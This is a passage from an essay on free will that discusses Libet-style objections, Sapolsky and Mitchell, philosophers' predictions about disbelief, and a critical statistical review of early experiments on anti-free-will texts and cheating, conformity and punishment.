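Eddy Nahmias objects that Libet's task is too unusual to support conclusions about ordinary choices, because the students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that they had consciously decided to move when they agreed to do the task, before any readiness potential began. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. The Brno customer, by contrast, noticed the extra 100 crowns, knew whose money it was, and had reasons both to keep it and to return it. Even if random activity settled when she stood up, it would not follow that it settled whether she kept the money.

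Neil Levy calls Libet's requirement an impossible demand, an objection that would apply even if the experiment had used choices like hers. If a decision is free only when a person consciously starts the process that leads to it, she must first consciously decide to start that process, and before that decide to make *that* decision, and so on. No brain activity could satisfy this requirement, so we learn nothing special about the brain from its failure to do so.

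The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued more broadly in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that people infer that they willed an act when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other cause, much as they infer causes elsewhere. In an experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a secret accomplice together moved a computer cursor over pictures of small objects. The accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object, and the participant heard the object's name before or after the stop. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the name a few seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or just after.

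Wegner showed that the feeling of willing can be wrong. That doesn't prove that intentions never cause anything, just as optical illusions don't prove that nobody ever sees. Mele points to studies in which people who formed a conscious intention to do something, such as getting a health check, at a particular time and place were much more likely to do it.

Psychological research on unconscious influences may trouble compatibilists more than Libet's timing experiments do, because many compatibilists base free will on the ability to respond to reasons. If people often act for reasons they don't recognise, they may have that ability less often than they think. But several well-known experiments of this kind have failed to replicate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such findings may not by themselves show that nobody is ever responsible.

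Many sceptics, including Levy, Pereboom and Caruso, also reject the argument from Libet. They have little need for it. In Pereboom's example, Plum consciously decides to kill White, and Pereboom still considers Plum blameless. Even if every conscious intention came a minute before the brain began to prepare a movement, Pereboom could still ask what caused the intention.

### Sapolsky and Mitchell

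The Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky asks the same question in *Determined* (2023). He compares the debate over Libet to judging a film by its last three minutes. To explain an act, he starts with the nerve cells that fired a second before and works backwards through what the person saw or smelled in the previous minutes, her hormones that morning, recent stress, her adolescence, her childhood, conditions in the womb, her genes, and the culture her ancestors created. Each cause has earlier causes, and he finds no gap where free will could enter. Francis Crick had also described people as the product of their nerve cells in a 1994 book. Psychologists later took an anti-free-will text from that book.

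Sapolsky's evidence mostly shows that these factors influence behaviour, which is weaker than showing that together they determine it. The amount of money influenced the customers in Brno but did not determine what any one of them would do. A brain-scanning experiment that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues published in 2008 has the same limitation. They used brain activity from several seconds before people reported deciding to predict which of two buttons they would press, but the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

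Sapolsky can answer that the remaining uncertainty is ignorance, which keeps shrinking. People once blamed epileptic seizures on demons and punished the sufferers, until medicine found the causes. That history is a good reason to expect more such discoveries, but a weaker reason to conclude that all the causes together leave only one possible outcome, because a cause can raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it. Biology also cannot establish determinism while physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics is deterministic.

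Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, uses that gap in *Free Agents*, also published in 2023. He argues that physics at the smallest scale does not fix the future and that nervous systems are noisy, so the low-level details leave more than one outcome open. He also argues that evolution has produced organisms that use this freedom. What a pattern of nerve activity means to an animal, such as food or danger, affects what the animal does next, and natural selection has shaped its brain to respond to that meaning. In his view, the whole organism, acting for its own reasons, helps settle which outcome occurs.

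Mitchell gives a plausible account of how a brain could be noisy and still act for reasons. A sceptic may doubt that the openness adds anything. If the customer's reasons favoured keeping the money and she kept it, the reasons explain the act, and a deterministic brain could have responded to them just as well. If her reasons were evenly balanced, Mitchell faces the same problem as Robert Kane does with his businesswoman, since nothing about the customer explains why she chose one option over the other.

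Sapolsky's argument has a similar problem. He challenges his opponents to find a nerve cell whose activity is independent of everything in the person's biological past, but compatibilists don't need such a cell. A childhood that taught the customer to count her change and think about the waiter is part of her biological past, but it works by giving her reasons, whereas a seizure moves her body whatever her reasons are. To show that both excuse her equally, Sapolsky needs a philosophical premise such as the one in Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, that a person can deserve blame only if she is responsible for the character she acts from. Mitchell rejects that requirement because a person shaped by nothing would have no character and no reasons to act on.

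## What philosophers predicted disbelief would do, 1962 to 2011

Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree about whether anyone has free will. Philosophers had also long argued about what would happen if people stopped believing in it. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Saul Smilansky (2025) calls the question of how to respond to the absence of free will "ethical and empirical" and mentions three answers. P. F. Strawson was not worried, because he thought a theory could not change how people feel about one another. Smilansky expects serious harm. Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Bruce Waller expect a kinder world. Each answer includes predictions about behaviour that could prove false.

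### Strawson and the reactive attitudes

P. F. Strawson, whose son Galen devised the Basic Argument, wrote *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) when many philosophers defended blame and punishment by arguing that they make people behave better, whether or not determinism is true. Strawson thought this left out something vital. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt will make you feel a resentment that the accident doesn't. People care a great deal about whether others show them goodwill, ill will or indifference, and Strawson called the feelings they have in response "reactive attitudes". These include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about one's own conduct.

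Suppose the waiter in Brno had to replace the missing 100 crowns out of his own pocket. He would stop resenting the customer if he learned that she had never noticed the extra money, but he would still see her as an ordinary person who owes him some consideration. If he learned instead that she had severe dementia, he would stop expecting that consideration and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing her as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. You can talk to a person you see this way, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with her. People sometimes take this attitude toward normal adults too, for example to rest from a difficult relationship, but they can't keep it up for long.

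Strawson asked whether belief in determinism would, or should, make people see everyone like this all the time. He thought not, because determinism doesn't imply that people never know when they are hurting someone, or that everyone is psychologically abnormal. He also found it practically inconceivable that a theory could make people give up ordinary relationships, which partly consist of being open to resentment and gratitude. Even if people could choose to give them up, he thought the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true.

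Waller objects that Strawson takes for granted what sceptics dispute, and Gregg Caruso endorses this objection in Ryan Lake's symposium on Waller's book *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*. Sceptics deny that even a competent and clear-sighted person deserves blame, so they aren't extending the usual excuses to everyone. Pereboom's murderer Plum is meant to be competent and clear-sighted, since he is neither ignorant nor deranged, and many readers still find him blameless. Strawson therefore hasn't shown that blame is fair, but he may be right that people can't stop blaming.

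Strawson's psychological claim is hard to test in a laboratory, because he denied only that the reactive attitudes would disappear. He accepted that people can modify and criticise them. If volunteers recommended a slightly shorter prison sentence after reading a text against free will, that would not prove him wrong. It would be stronger evidence against him if convinced determinists regularly stopped feeling resentment and gratitude altogether.

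### Smilansky's case for illusion

Smilansky set out his illusionism at length in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000). His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Most people believe that they have libertarian free will, and that just reward and punishment depend on it.
2. Nobody has libertarian free will.
3. The control that compatibilists describe is real, but it cannot support everything that people now base on their libertarian belief.
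4. If people came to accept this, they would feel less guilt, make less effort and show less respect for innocence.
5. It is therefore better to leave the belief alone.

Psychologists have since investigated step 1 by asking what ordinary people mean by free will. Smilansky disagrees with the sceptics at step 3, and he complains that many readers take him for a hard determinist who adds some compatibilism for practical reasons. It would be monstrous to punish a baby who wakes his parents at night for milk, but fine to tell off a seventeen-year-old who did the same. Smilansky thinks respect for persons requires us to take such differences into account even if determinism is true, but he also thinks this kind of justification is shallow, because the seventeen-year-old did not ultimately make himself the way he is.

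The prediction about guilt has the clearest mechanism. Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, restates his worry about what he calls the future retrospective excuse. If the Brno customer looking at the extra 100 crowns believes that nobody ever deserves blame, she knows she will have an excuse afterwards, so she may not try as hard to resist temptation. The excuse is weaker than it looks, since sceptics would still say that she had acted wrongly, and the owner could still ban her. But people may use it as readily as they would a good excuse.

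Smilansky illustrates his worry about effort with a mother who struggles for decades against poverty to bring up her children. He thinks that if everything she did was the inevitable result of factors beyond her control, her children can be glad she did it but can't give her deep credit, and she can't take real pride in it. He fears that people who see their lives this way will lose motivation. The example doesn't support that fear very well, because a devoted mother presumably works for her children's sake rather than for credit. The fear is more plausible for athletes, or for anyone who works mainly to earn admiration.

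Smilansky thinks that linking punishment to what a person could control may be humanity's greatest moral achievement. He cites the Book of Ezekiel, which rejects the idea that sons should be punished for their fathers' sins. If everyone is innocent in the deepest sense, he expects the distinction between guilty and innocent to matter less, and officials to become more willing to sacrifice individuals for good results. He worries more about a gradual lowering of the standards for prosecuting and convicting people than about dramatic scapegoating.

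Smilansky admits that no society has tried to live without belief in moral responsibility, and he treats this as a reason not to risk it. It also leaves him with no direct evidence for step 4. If anything, the nearest historical case he discusses counts against him. Calvinists believed in predestination, which seems to rule out free will, yet they had strict moral codes and held one another to account. Smilansky doubts that they ever really absorbed the denial of free will. If he is right, the harm should depend on how deeply a person's belief changes, and an experiment whose manipulation check shows only a small change would leave his prediction largely untested.

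### Lying or keeping quiet

Illusionism faces a moral objection even if all its predictions are correct. Someone who knows a belief is false but wants other people to keep it has to deceive them or say nothing. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, an essay on the website Naturalism.org, objects that Smilansky's view could motivate systematic deception, and that such deception would be impossible, unnecessary and undesirable.

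Smilansky thinks people already believe in free will, so he isn't proposing to plant a new falsehood. He says we should maintain the illusion, or at least passively tolerate it, and question it only when doing philosophy. He admits that this is "somewhat demeaning". Keeping quiet is milder than lying, but it may not be enough, because, as Smilansky points out, the public now hears from popular books and well-known scientists that there is no free will. To protect the belief from these claims, someone would have to argue for it in public while thinking it false.

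Waller also objects that the illusion harms prisoners most, a complaint Smilansky says he takes seriously. If prisoners suffer because the public thinks they deserve it, a philosopher who knows better and keeps quiet is helping to support an unjust system.

### The optimists

Thomas Nadelhoffer defended the opposite policy, disillusionism, in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if ordinary beliefs about responsibility are mistaken, philosophers and psychologists should help correct them, especially since these beliefs arguably encourage revenge, hatred and intolerance. Pereboom, Waller and Caruso agree. As optimistic sceptics, they think people could live without basic desert and would be better off. Spinoza hoped for much the same in the seventeenth century.

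Waller traces belief in moral responsibility largely to what he calls the strike-back emotion, an urge to retaliate that humans share with rats and chimpanzees. He is glad to feel anger at acts of cruelty, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how we should treat people. He points to countries such as Sweden and Finland, which put less emphasis on retribution, as evidence that societies can do without much of the blame system. Lake suggests that people there may believe in moral responsibility as firmly as anyone but connect it less with punishment. Lake's explanation is at least as good as Waller's, because a short prison sentence doesn't show that the judge or the public has stopped believing in desert.

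Pereboom has done the most to describe what would replace the reactive attitudes. He thinks resentment and indignation presuppose basic desert and often provoke resistance instead of reconciliation. He recommends moral concern, disappointment, sorrow and resolve instead. The waiter could tell the customer that she had cost him 100 crowns, that he was disappointed in her and that he wanted the money back. She would learn everything she would have learned from an angry outburst. Instead of guilt, she could feel deep sorrow about what she did and resolve to change. Gratitude would no longer imply that the other person deserves praise, but thankfulness and joy would remain. People already thank small children in this spirit. None of this requires Strawson's objective attitude, since the waiter is still reasoning with the customer.

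Smilansky asks what a free-will sceptic can say to a wrongdoer who shrugs. The sceptic can explain, encourage and protest, but cannot tell her that she deserves blame. He also doubts that children who never learned to blame themselves would grow up to behave responsibly, a prediction that would take a generation to test.

The optimists don't expect anger to vanish. Caruso says he would probably feel resentment at once if someone seriously wronged his wife and daughter. He borrows the philosopher Shaun Nichols's distinction between immediate emotional reactions and slower ones that leave room for reflection, and expects scepticism to affect mainly the slower ones, including views about sentencing and war. This brings him closer to Strawson than their theories suggest. It also means experimenters should look for the effects of disbelief in considered judgements about punishment rather than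 in immediate anger.

### Right and wrong without desert

Peter van Inwagen tells of a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility. When someone stole some of his books, the philosopher called it "a shoddy thing to do". Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently say this while denying that the thief was morally responsible. Sceptics disagree, arguing that if a degenerative brain disease turned a man into a serial killer, we could excuse him and still say the killings were terrible.

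Obligation is harder to preserve. Many philosophers accept Immanuel Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". If determinism means the customer could not have returned the money, then it seems false that she ought to have returned it. Waller rejects the principle, and several studies have found that ordinary people don't accept it either. Pereboom keeps it but changes the meaning of "ought". On his account, when we tell the customer she ought to return the money next time, we are recommending it, and the recommendation may help bring it about. This works well for future actions, but Pereboom gives up the claim that she had an obligation to return the money last time, so he preserves somewhat less of ordinary morality than optimists sometimes suggest.

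### Quarantine

Sceptics cannot accept retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to. They still need a way to deal with violent people. Pereboom's answer, which Caruso has developed further, is a comparison with disease:

1. A violent criminal does not deserve, in the basic sense, to suffer for his crimes.
2. Many people who carry a dangerous disease are not responsible in any sense for having caught it.
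3. It is sometimes right to quarantine them anyway, because other people have a right to protect themselves.
4. For the same reason, it can be right to confine the criminal.

Pereboom and Caruso appeal to the right of self-defence rather than to good results in general, so the state may not treat a prisoner more harshly than public safety requires, even if harsher treatment would deter others from crime. Less dangerous people should face milder restrictions, and for some minor crimes the state could perhaps justify only monitoring. Just as fairness requires doctors to try to cure people in quarantine, it requires prisons to try to rehabilitate the people they hold. Caruso adds a prevention programme, modelled on public health, that addresses the social causes of crime.

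The comparison with quarantine has a serious weakness because people in quarantine need not have done anything wrong. Health officials can isolate a traveller before she infects anyone. If danger justifies confinement, it is unclear why the police should wait for a man to attack someone before locking him up. The libertarian John Lemos argues that a system of punishment without desert could lead to punishing people who have committed no crime. Pereboom and Caruso reply that innocent people pose no direct threat. This rules out framing an innocent man to calm a mob, but a man can be dangerous before he has committed a crime.

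Farah Focquaert, who shares much of Waller's outlook, warns about false positives in any system that tests people for dangerousness. Suppose 100 men out of 10,000 will commit a serious assault, and a test identifies 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. It would flag 585 men, 495 of whom would not commit a serious assault. Sceptics can refuse to confine anyone on such poor evidence. But if a much more accurate test became available, they could not object, as a retributivist could, that the men had not yet done anything to deserve confinement.

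Waller thinks belief in moral responsibility leads to the punishment of innocent people. Lemos instead blames the strike-back emotion, and suggests that belief in moral responsibility may restrain it. Their disagreement is factual, and experiments on punishment provide evidence on part of it.

### The predictions side by side

These philosophers were mostly thinking about whole lives and societies, not single laboratory sessions, so the entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from their views. The optimists' predictions also assume that people understand what scepticism does not rule out and have had time to get used to it. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes their view harder to refute with a short experiment.

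| If people stop believing in free will | P. F. Strawson | Smilansky | Optimistic sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Little change, because guilt survives* | More, because people can expect to excuse themselves afterwards | No lasting increase, because right and wrong still matter* |
| Helping | Little change, because goodwill and gratitude survive* | Less, because helpers receive less appreciation* | No lasting decrease, because people still care about one another* |
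| Effort | Little change* | Less, because success earns no deep credit | No lasting decrease, and perhaps more, because blame holds people back* |
| Punishment | The readiness to punish survives, perhaps in a modified form | Weaker protection for the innocent | Less support for retribution, but continued support for protection and rehabilitation |
| Well-being | Little change; isolation if people somehow did become wholly detached | Worse, because people lose self-respect and a sense of value | As good or better, because there is less anger and relationships improve |

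## The first experiments, 2008 to 2014

When Kathleen Vohs of the University of Minnesota and Jonathan Schooler of the University of British Columbia began their work, they knew of no experiments testing such predictions. Their paper *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008) reported that students who had just read a text arguing against free will cheated more than other students. Over the next six years, other psychologists, many of them working with Roy Baumeister at Florida State University, used similar texts to look for effects on helping, aggression, guilt, conformity, brain activity and punishment.

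### Twenty sums and a space bar

In the first experiment, 30 undergraduates came to the laboratory one at a time and read one of two passages, chosen at random, from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994). One passage claims that rational people, including most scientists, now recognise free will as an illusion, a side effect of how the mind is built. *Lost in the Crowd* (Moynihan, Igou and van Tilburg, 2018), which used a slightly altered version, quotes a line telling readers that their sense of free will is "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". The control passage is about consciousness and does not discuss free will.

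The students then filled in questionnaires about free will and their mood, and did 20 sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter told them that a fault in the computer would make it show the answer to each sum while they were still working on it, unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter also said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but that they should try to solve the sums honestly. In fact the computer recorded the presses, and Vohs and Schooler counted each sum without one as cheating.

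The manipulation check found the expected difference. Students who had read the anti-free-will passage scored 13.6 on belief in free will, against 16.8 in the control group. They also let the answer appear for 14.00 of the 20 sums on average, against 9.67. The standard deviations were 4.17 and 5.58, which combine to 4.93 if the groups were equal in size, so the effect size is

d = (14.00 − 9.67) / 4.93 = 0.88.

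That is a large effect, about twice the gap between the two groups of customers in Brno. But with only 30 students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from less than one sum to about eight.

The printed statistics also contain an inconsistency. Researchers get the p-value for a difference like this from t, which is the difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to the next. With 15 students in each group, the printed averages and standard deviations give

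t = (14.00 − 9.67) / (4.93 × √(1/15 + 1/15)) = 2.41.

Vohs and Schooler report a t of 3.04 for cheating. Unequal group sizes can't explain the discrepancy, because no division of the 30 students gives a t above about 2.44. The same calculation for the manipulation check gives 3.29, almost exactly the reported 3.28, so the groups were probably equal and one of the cheating figures is probably an error. If the error is in t, the p-value rises from about .005 to about .02, which is still below the usual threshold of .05.

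A more basic problem is that a student could "cheat" by doing nothing. Vohs and Schooler acknowledged that the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. Even the control students let almost half the answers appear, and it is hard to believe they were all cheating deliberately. Some may have become absorbed in the arithmetic and forgotten the space bar. Vohs and Schooler compared the task to keeping too much change from a shop clerk. That describes the Brno customer exactly, but she knew she had 100 crowns that weren't hers, whereas the students gained only a little less work.

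According to the paper's subtitle, encouraging a belief in *determinism* increases cheating. But in this experiment the passage had no detectable effect on answers about scientific causation, the part of the questionnaire closest to determinism. It had no detectable effect on belief in fate either, which is some evidence that the students hadn't simply become fatalists. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either belief.

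### Dollar coins and a shredder

Vohs and Schooler designed their second experiment so that nobody could cheat by accident. They also replaced the Crick passage with a method for changing people's moods that the psychologist Emmett Velten had published in 1968. Participants got a booklet of 15 statements, one to a page, and thought about each for a minute until a recorded voice told them to turn over. Some booklets argued against free will ("Ultimately, we are biological computers"), some supported it ("Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will"), and some contained neutral facts about things like sugar cane.

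All the participants, including the comparison group that had no booklet, then worked on 15 practice problems for the Graduate Record Examination, an American exam for entry to graduate school, and earned a dollar for each correct answer. In three of the five conditions, the experimenter looked at her phone and said she had forgotten a meeting. She asked the participants to mark their own answers, take their pay from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answer sheets. In the other two conditions, she marked the answers and paid the participants herself.

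| Statements | Who marked and paid | What the condition was for |
|---|---|---|
| Against free will | The participants | To see whether the statements increase cheating |
| In favour of free will | The participants | To see whether a stronger belief reduces cheating |
| Neutral | The participants | To see how much people take when nothing has challenged their belief |
| Against free will | The experimenter | To check that the statements don't make people better at the problems |
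| None | The experimenter | To see how many problems people really solve |

Participants who had read the statements against free will and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups, which did not differ detectably from one another. Even the neutral group, who could also have cheated, took about as much as people earned when the experimenter did the marking.

Shredding kept the participants anonymous, but it meant the researchers knew only how many coins each group of two to five had taken, not what each person had done. Vohs and Schooler admitted that one or two people in a group might have done all the cheating.

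This also affected the statistics. Suppose four students together take 44 dollars. The published analysis would give each of them a score of 11 and count four observations, although the researchers had observed only one total. Counting it four times makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a corrected version of the paper, Vohs and Schooler report much weaker results:

| Test | As published | As corrected |
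|---|---|---|
| Do the five averages differ at all? | F(4, 114) = 5.68, p < .01 | F(4, 67) = 2.30, p = .068 |
| Did the self-paid group that read against free will take more than the other four? | t(114) = 4.48, p < .01 | t(67) = 2.68, p = .01 |

The figures 114 and 67 depend on the number of separate observations, which falls from 119 to 72. The other statistics imply that 73 students paid themselves and the experimenter paid the other 46. If each of those 46 students counts as one observation, 26 observations remain for the 73 who paid themselves, or one for every 2.8 students. That ratio roughly fits groups of two to five, so the corrected analysis seems to count each group once, as it should.

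The overall test is no longer significant at the .05 level, but the planned comparison still is. The comparison is the better test because the hypothesis was about one particular group. But it deserves full weight only if the researchers chose it before they saw the data, and psychologists in 2008 rarely left a public record of such plans. The corrected version also repeats the original problem in one part of the analysis, where it still correlates each student's belief in free will with the average payment in her group (r = −.47). It still reports t = 12.54 for the difference in belief between the pro-free-will and neutral groups, which is impossible given the printed averages and standard deviations. Those imply a value a little above 2.

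The two experiments therefore gave some evidence that anti-free-will texts increase cheating, but much weaker evidence than the published p-values suggested. *Many Labs 5*, a later replication project, notes that Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found no such effect in 2015.

According to a later account by Schooler and colleagues, participants in both experiments believed that the reading and the task belonged to separate studies. This precaution makes a demand effect less likely, because people who see no connection between a text and a test have less reason to behave as the text suggests. The 2008 paper doesn't mention it, so anyone who repeated the experiments from the paper alone would have left it out.

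### Helping, hot sauce and guilt

In 2009 Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and C. Nathan DeWall published three studies of how people treat others. Seto (2026), in *Belief in Free Will*, describes them as extending Vohs and Schooler's work, with the same statement-reading method. In the first, people who had read statements against free will said they were less likely to help others. In the second, the researchers instead measured the beliefs people already had, and found that those with a weaker belief in free will were less helpful.

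The third study measured aggression by how much hot sauce participants served to a stranger who supposedly disliked spicy food. Those who had read the statements against free will served more. Psychologists use hot sauce because they can weigh it and because it can hurt someone without doing serious harm.

Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that being helpful and holding back aggression both take effort, and that people who doubt free will are less willing to make that effort. On this view, disbelief leaves selfish and automatic impulses unchecked rather than making people hostile. Smilansky's view suggests a different reason to expect less help, which is that helpers would receive less appreciation.

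The hot sauce study is the most persuasive of the three because it randomly assigned people to groups and measured what they actually did. The first study measured only what people said they would do, and someone who has just spent 15 minutes on statements about biological computers may give gloomier answers to all sorts of questions. The second can't show that belief affects helping, since another characteristic might lead people both to believe in free will and to help others. The entry for *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication, of the link between belief and willingness to help.

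In *Guilty, free, and wise*, Stillman and Baumeister (2010) studied how people learn from their own wrongdoing. Guilt can help a person learn from a mistake and behave better next time. In three studies, people learned less from emotional experiences after the researchers had induced them to disbelieve in free will. People with more psychopathic traits, who respond less to emotion, also learned less.

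This result bears on a disagreement between Smilansky and Pereboom. Smilansky expects people who stop blaming themselves to behave less responsibly, whereas Pereboom thinks that sorrow and a resolve to change can replace guilt. The result seems to fit Smilansky's view, but it doesn't test Pereboom's proposal, because a short text against free will only undermines guilt and offers nothing in its place. To test the proposal, researchers would need people who had learned to respond to their mistakes with sorrow and resolve, which nobody in these studies had done.

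### Conformity

Resisting other people's opinions can take effort too. In *Determined to conform*, Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister (2013) asked whether disbelief in free will makes people more likely to go along with a group. In their first study, a survey, people with a weaker belief in free will said they would conform more often in various situations. In the second, people judged paintings after seeing opinions supposedly given by other participants. Those induced to disbelieve in free will followed these opinions more closely than a control group and a group encouraged to believe.

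The paintings were a sensible choice because an abstract picture has no correct rating. Someone who copies an answer to a sum, by contrast, may simply think that other people are better at arithmetic. Smith (2019), in *Determined To Conform?*, repeated this study with 129 people, six abstract paintings and ratings from 23 imaginary earlier participants, and found no effect on conformity.

Statements against free will are rather bleak, and any bleak message might make people fall back on the opinions of others. In their third study, Alquist and colleagues tested this alternative explanation by adding a group who read statements that threatened their sense of meaning without denying free will. Seto quotes one that began "Sometimes the world seems like a colony of ants". People induced to disbelieve in free will copied the experimenter's examples more than this group did.

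That is good evidence that bleakness doesn't explain everything, provided the two sets of statements were equally bleak. Moynihan and colleagues still think meaninglessness plays a part. In one of their experiments, with 85 people, the Crick passage made life seem less meaningful, and they suggest that people conform in order to escape this feeling.

The third study is more vulnerable to a different objection. In one version of the method, participants read the statements and then rewrote them, which Seto says was meant to make them reflect actively on the ideas. Someone willing to restate an experimenter's claims about free will may also be willing to copy an experimenter's examples. If participants took the statements against free will as a stronger hint about how to behave, they might have conformed more without changing their minds.

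### A smaller readiness potential

Rigoni, Kühn and colleagues (2011), in *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation*, measured the readiness potential, the slow change in brain voltage that Benjamin Libet had recorded before people moved. They found that it was smaller in people who had read a text arguing against free will. The difference appeared more than a second before the time at which participants reported deciding to move.

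*Does Belief in Free Will Lead to Action?*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, quotes the claim that such effects occur at "a deep level of brain activity". This matters because a demand effect can easily change a participant's questionnaire answers, but she would not know how to shrink her readiness potential.

She could, however, put less effort into the task, which might shrink her readiness potential. A person who has just read that her decisions are an illusion may see little point in an experiment about spontaneous decisions. A British Psychological Society digest explained the result as people investing less intention in their movements, but it also quoted the researchers' admission that how disbelief affects effort "is an open question". That explanation became harder to defend a year later, when Aaron Schurger and his colleagues argued that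 much of the readiness potential may come from averaging random brain activity. If they are right, a smaller potential need not mean that a person intended less.

The text also makes the result hard to interpret. An extract in Discover's *Free Will Is In The Brain* compares belief in the soul to belief in a flat earth and says that science has "no need for the religious concept of a soul". Someone could accept this and still be a compatibilist. If the text changed people's brain activity, it might have done so by attacking dualism, the belief that the mind or soul is separate from the body.

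### Less control, less restraint?

Vohs and Schooler suggested three reasons their participants might have cheated, but did not claim to know the cause. People who think that outside forces determine their behaviour may lose the motivation to resist temptation and ask "why bother?" They may feel less like agents, or they may treat the denial of free will as "the ultimate excuse" for doing whatever they want. The last suggestion closely resembles Smilansky's future retrospective excuse.

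Most of the later work relied on some version of the first two. The proposal is that the text weakens a person's belief in free will, so that she feels less in control of what she does. She then makes less effort to restrain herself, and she cheats, refuses to help or follows the crowd. By 2014 the evidence for the separate steps was very uneven:

| Step | What researchers had measured |
|---|---|
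| The text weakens belief in free will | Vohs and Schooler found this in both experiments |
| Weaker belief lowers the sense of control | Some tests found no change; one found a drop after the Crick passage |
| A lower sense of control weakens self-restraint | Researchers had tested the effect of the text on self-control tasks, with mixed results, but had not isolated this step |
| Weaker self-restraint changes behaviour | Researchers had measured the behaviour and inferred the loss of restraint |

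Vohs and Schooler had evidence for the first step beyond the manipulation check. In their first experiment, the students who believed least in free will also cheated most (r = −.53). Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, which passage a student had read made no further difference, as we should expect if the passage works by changing the belief. But random assignment decided only who read which passage, not what anyone believed afterwards. If the passage left some students bored or discouraged, they might have given lower answers on the questionnaire and also neglected to press the space bar, which would produce the same pattern.

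The evidence for the second step looks worse. Moynihan and colleagues report that, according to Baumeister's 2009 paper, the method does not seem to change people's sense of agency or accountability, or their locus of control, meaning how much they think they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. If the proposal is correct, these feelings should have changed.

Schooler and colleagues later tested the self-control explanation more directly. They started from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy that demanding tasks use up. If reading an anti-free-will text also uses it up, people should then do worse on tasks that require self-control. The results were mixed. In one experiment, 63 people tried not to think about a purple elephant, and they did equally well whether they had read an article for or against free will. In another,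 with 60 people, those who had read the article against free will solved about as many arithmetic problems as the others but took longer. In an online study of 800 people, those who had read an anti-free-will text solved slightly fewer anagrams, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same online study and an earlier one with 184 people found no effect on how much self-control people thought they had. In a third, with 314 people, the Crick passage lowered these scores, but a different essay against free will had less effect. So only some texts may change people's sense of control, and that is too little evidence to conclude that such a change explains all the behavioural results.

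Schooler and colleagues treated failures of the depletion account as indirect support for the rival idea that people use the text as an excuse. This is weak support, because both explanations could be wrong. The theory of ego depletion has since done badly in large replications. A direct test of the excuse explanation would have to find out what people tell themselves when tempted, and the researchers didn't ask participants about this in these experiments.

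### Lighter sentences

Free will sceptics had predicted benefits as well as costs. Pereboom, Waller and Caruso all expect people who stop believing in basic desert to care less about retribution but no less about protecting the public. Shariff, Greene and colleagues, including Vohs, Schooler and Baumeister, tested a very similar prediction in the four studies reported in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014).

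The first was an online survey of 244 Americans. It measured belief in free will with items such as "People have complete control over the decisions they make", a stronger claim than most philosophers who believe in free will would accept. As the sceptics would have hoped, stronger belief went with more support for punishing criminals because they deserve it, but had no detectable link with support for punishment that aims at good results, such as deterrence. An increase of one standard deviation in belief was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in support for retribution, or 0.16 after controlling for age, sex, education, religion and politics.

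In the second study, 46 students read either the anti-free-will Crick passage or a neutral one, and then imagined themselves as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. The researchers wanted to remove every reason for punishing him except retribution. They told the students that he would first spend two years in a treatment that almost always works, and that both sides in the trial agreed that holding him any longer would not deter anybody else. The students then chose a sentence from seven options:

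| Score | Sentence after the treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | No prison |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 years |
| 4 | 10 years |
| 5 | 25 years, with a chance of parole after 15 |
| 6 | 25 years without parole |
| 7 | Life without parole |

The average score was 2.91 after the anti-free-will passage and 3.96 after the neutral one (d = 0.82). Shariff and colleagues describe this as roughly five years in prison compared with ten. The difference on their scale is real, but the conversion to years is loose because the steps between the options are unequal. An average score near 4 does not mean that the average sentence was ten years.

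The effect is also much larger than the other results would lead one to expect. Shariff and colleagues did not report a manipulation check for these 46 students. They tested the passages on a separate sample of about 200 people, and the statistics from that test imply that the anti-free-will passage lowered belief by roughly 0.35 standard deviations. If belief affected retribution as strongly as the survey's figure of 0.24 suggests, the passage should have reduced support for retribution by

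0.35 × 0.24 = 0.08

standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect they found. This calculation is rough, since the studies used different questions and the survey shows only a correlation. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else contributed. The passage may reduce blame in ways that the questionnaire doesn't capture, some students may have guessed the hypothesis, or a small sample may have produced an exaggerated result.

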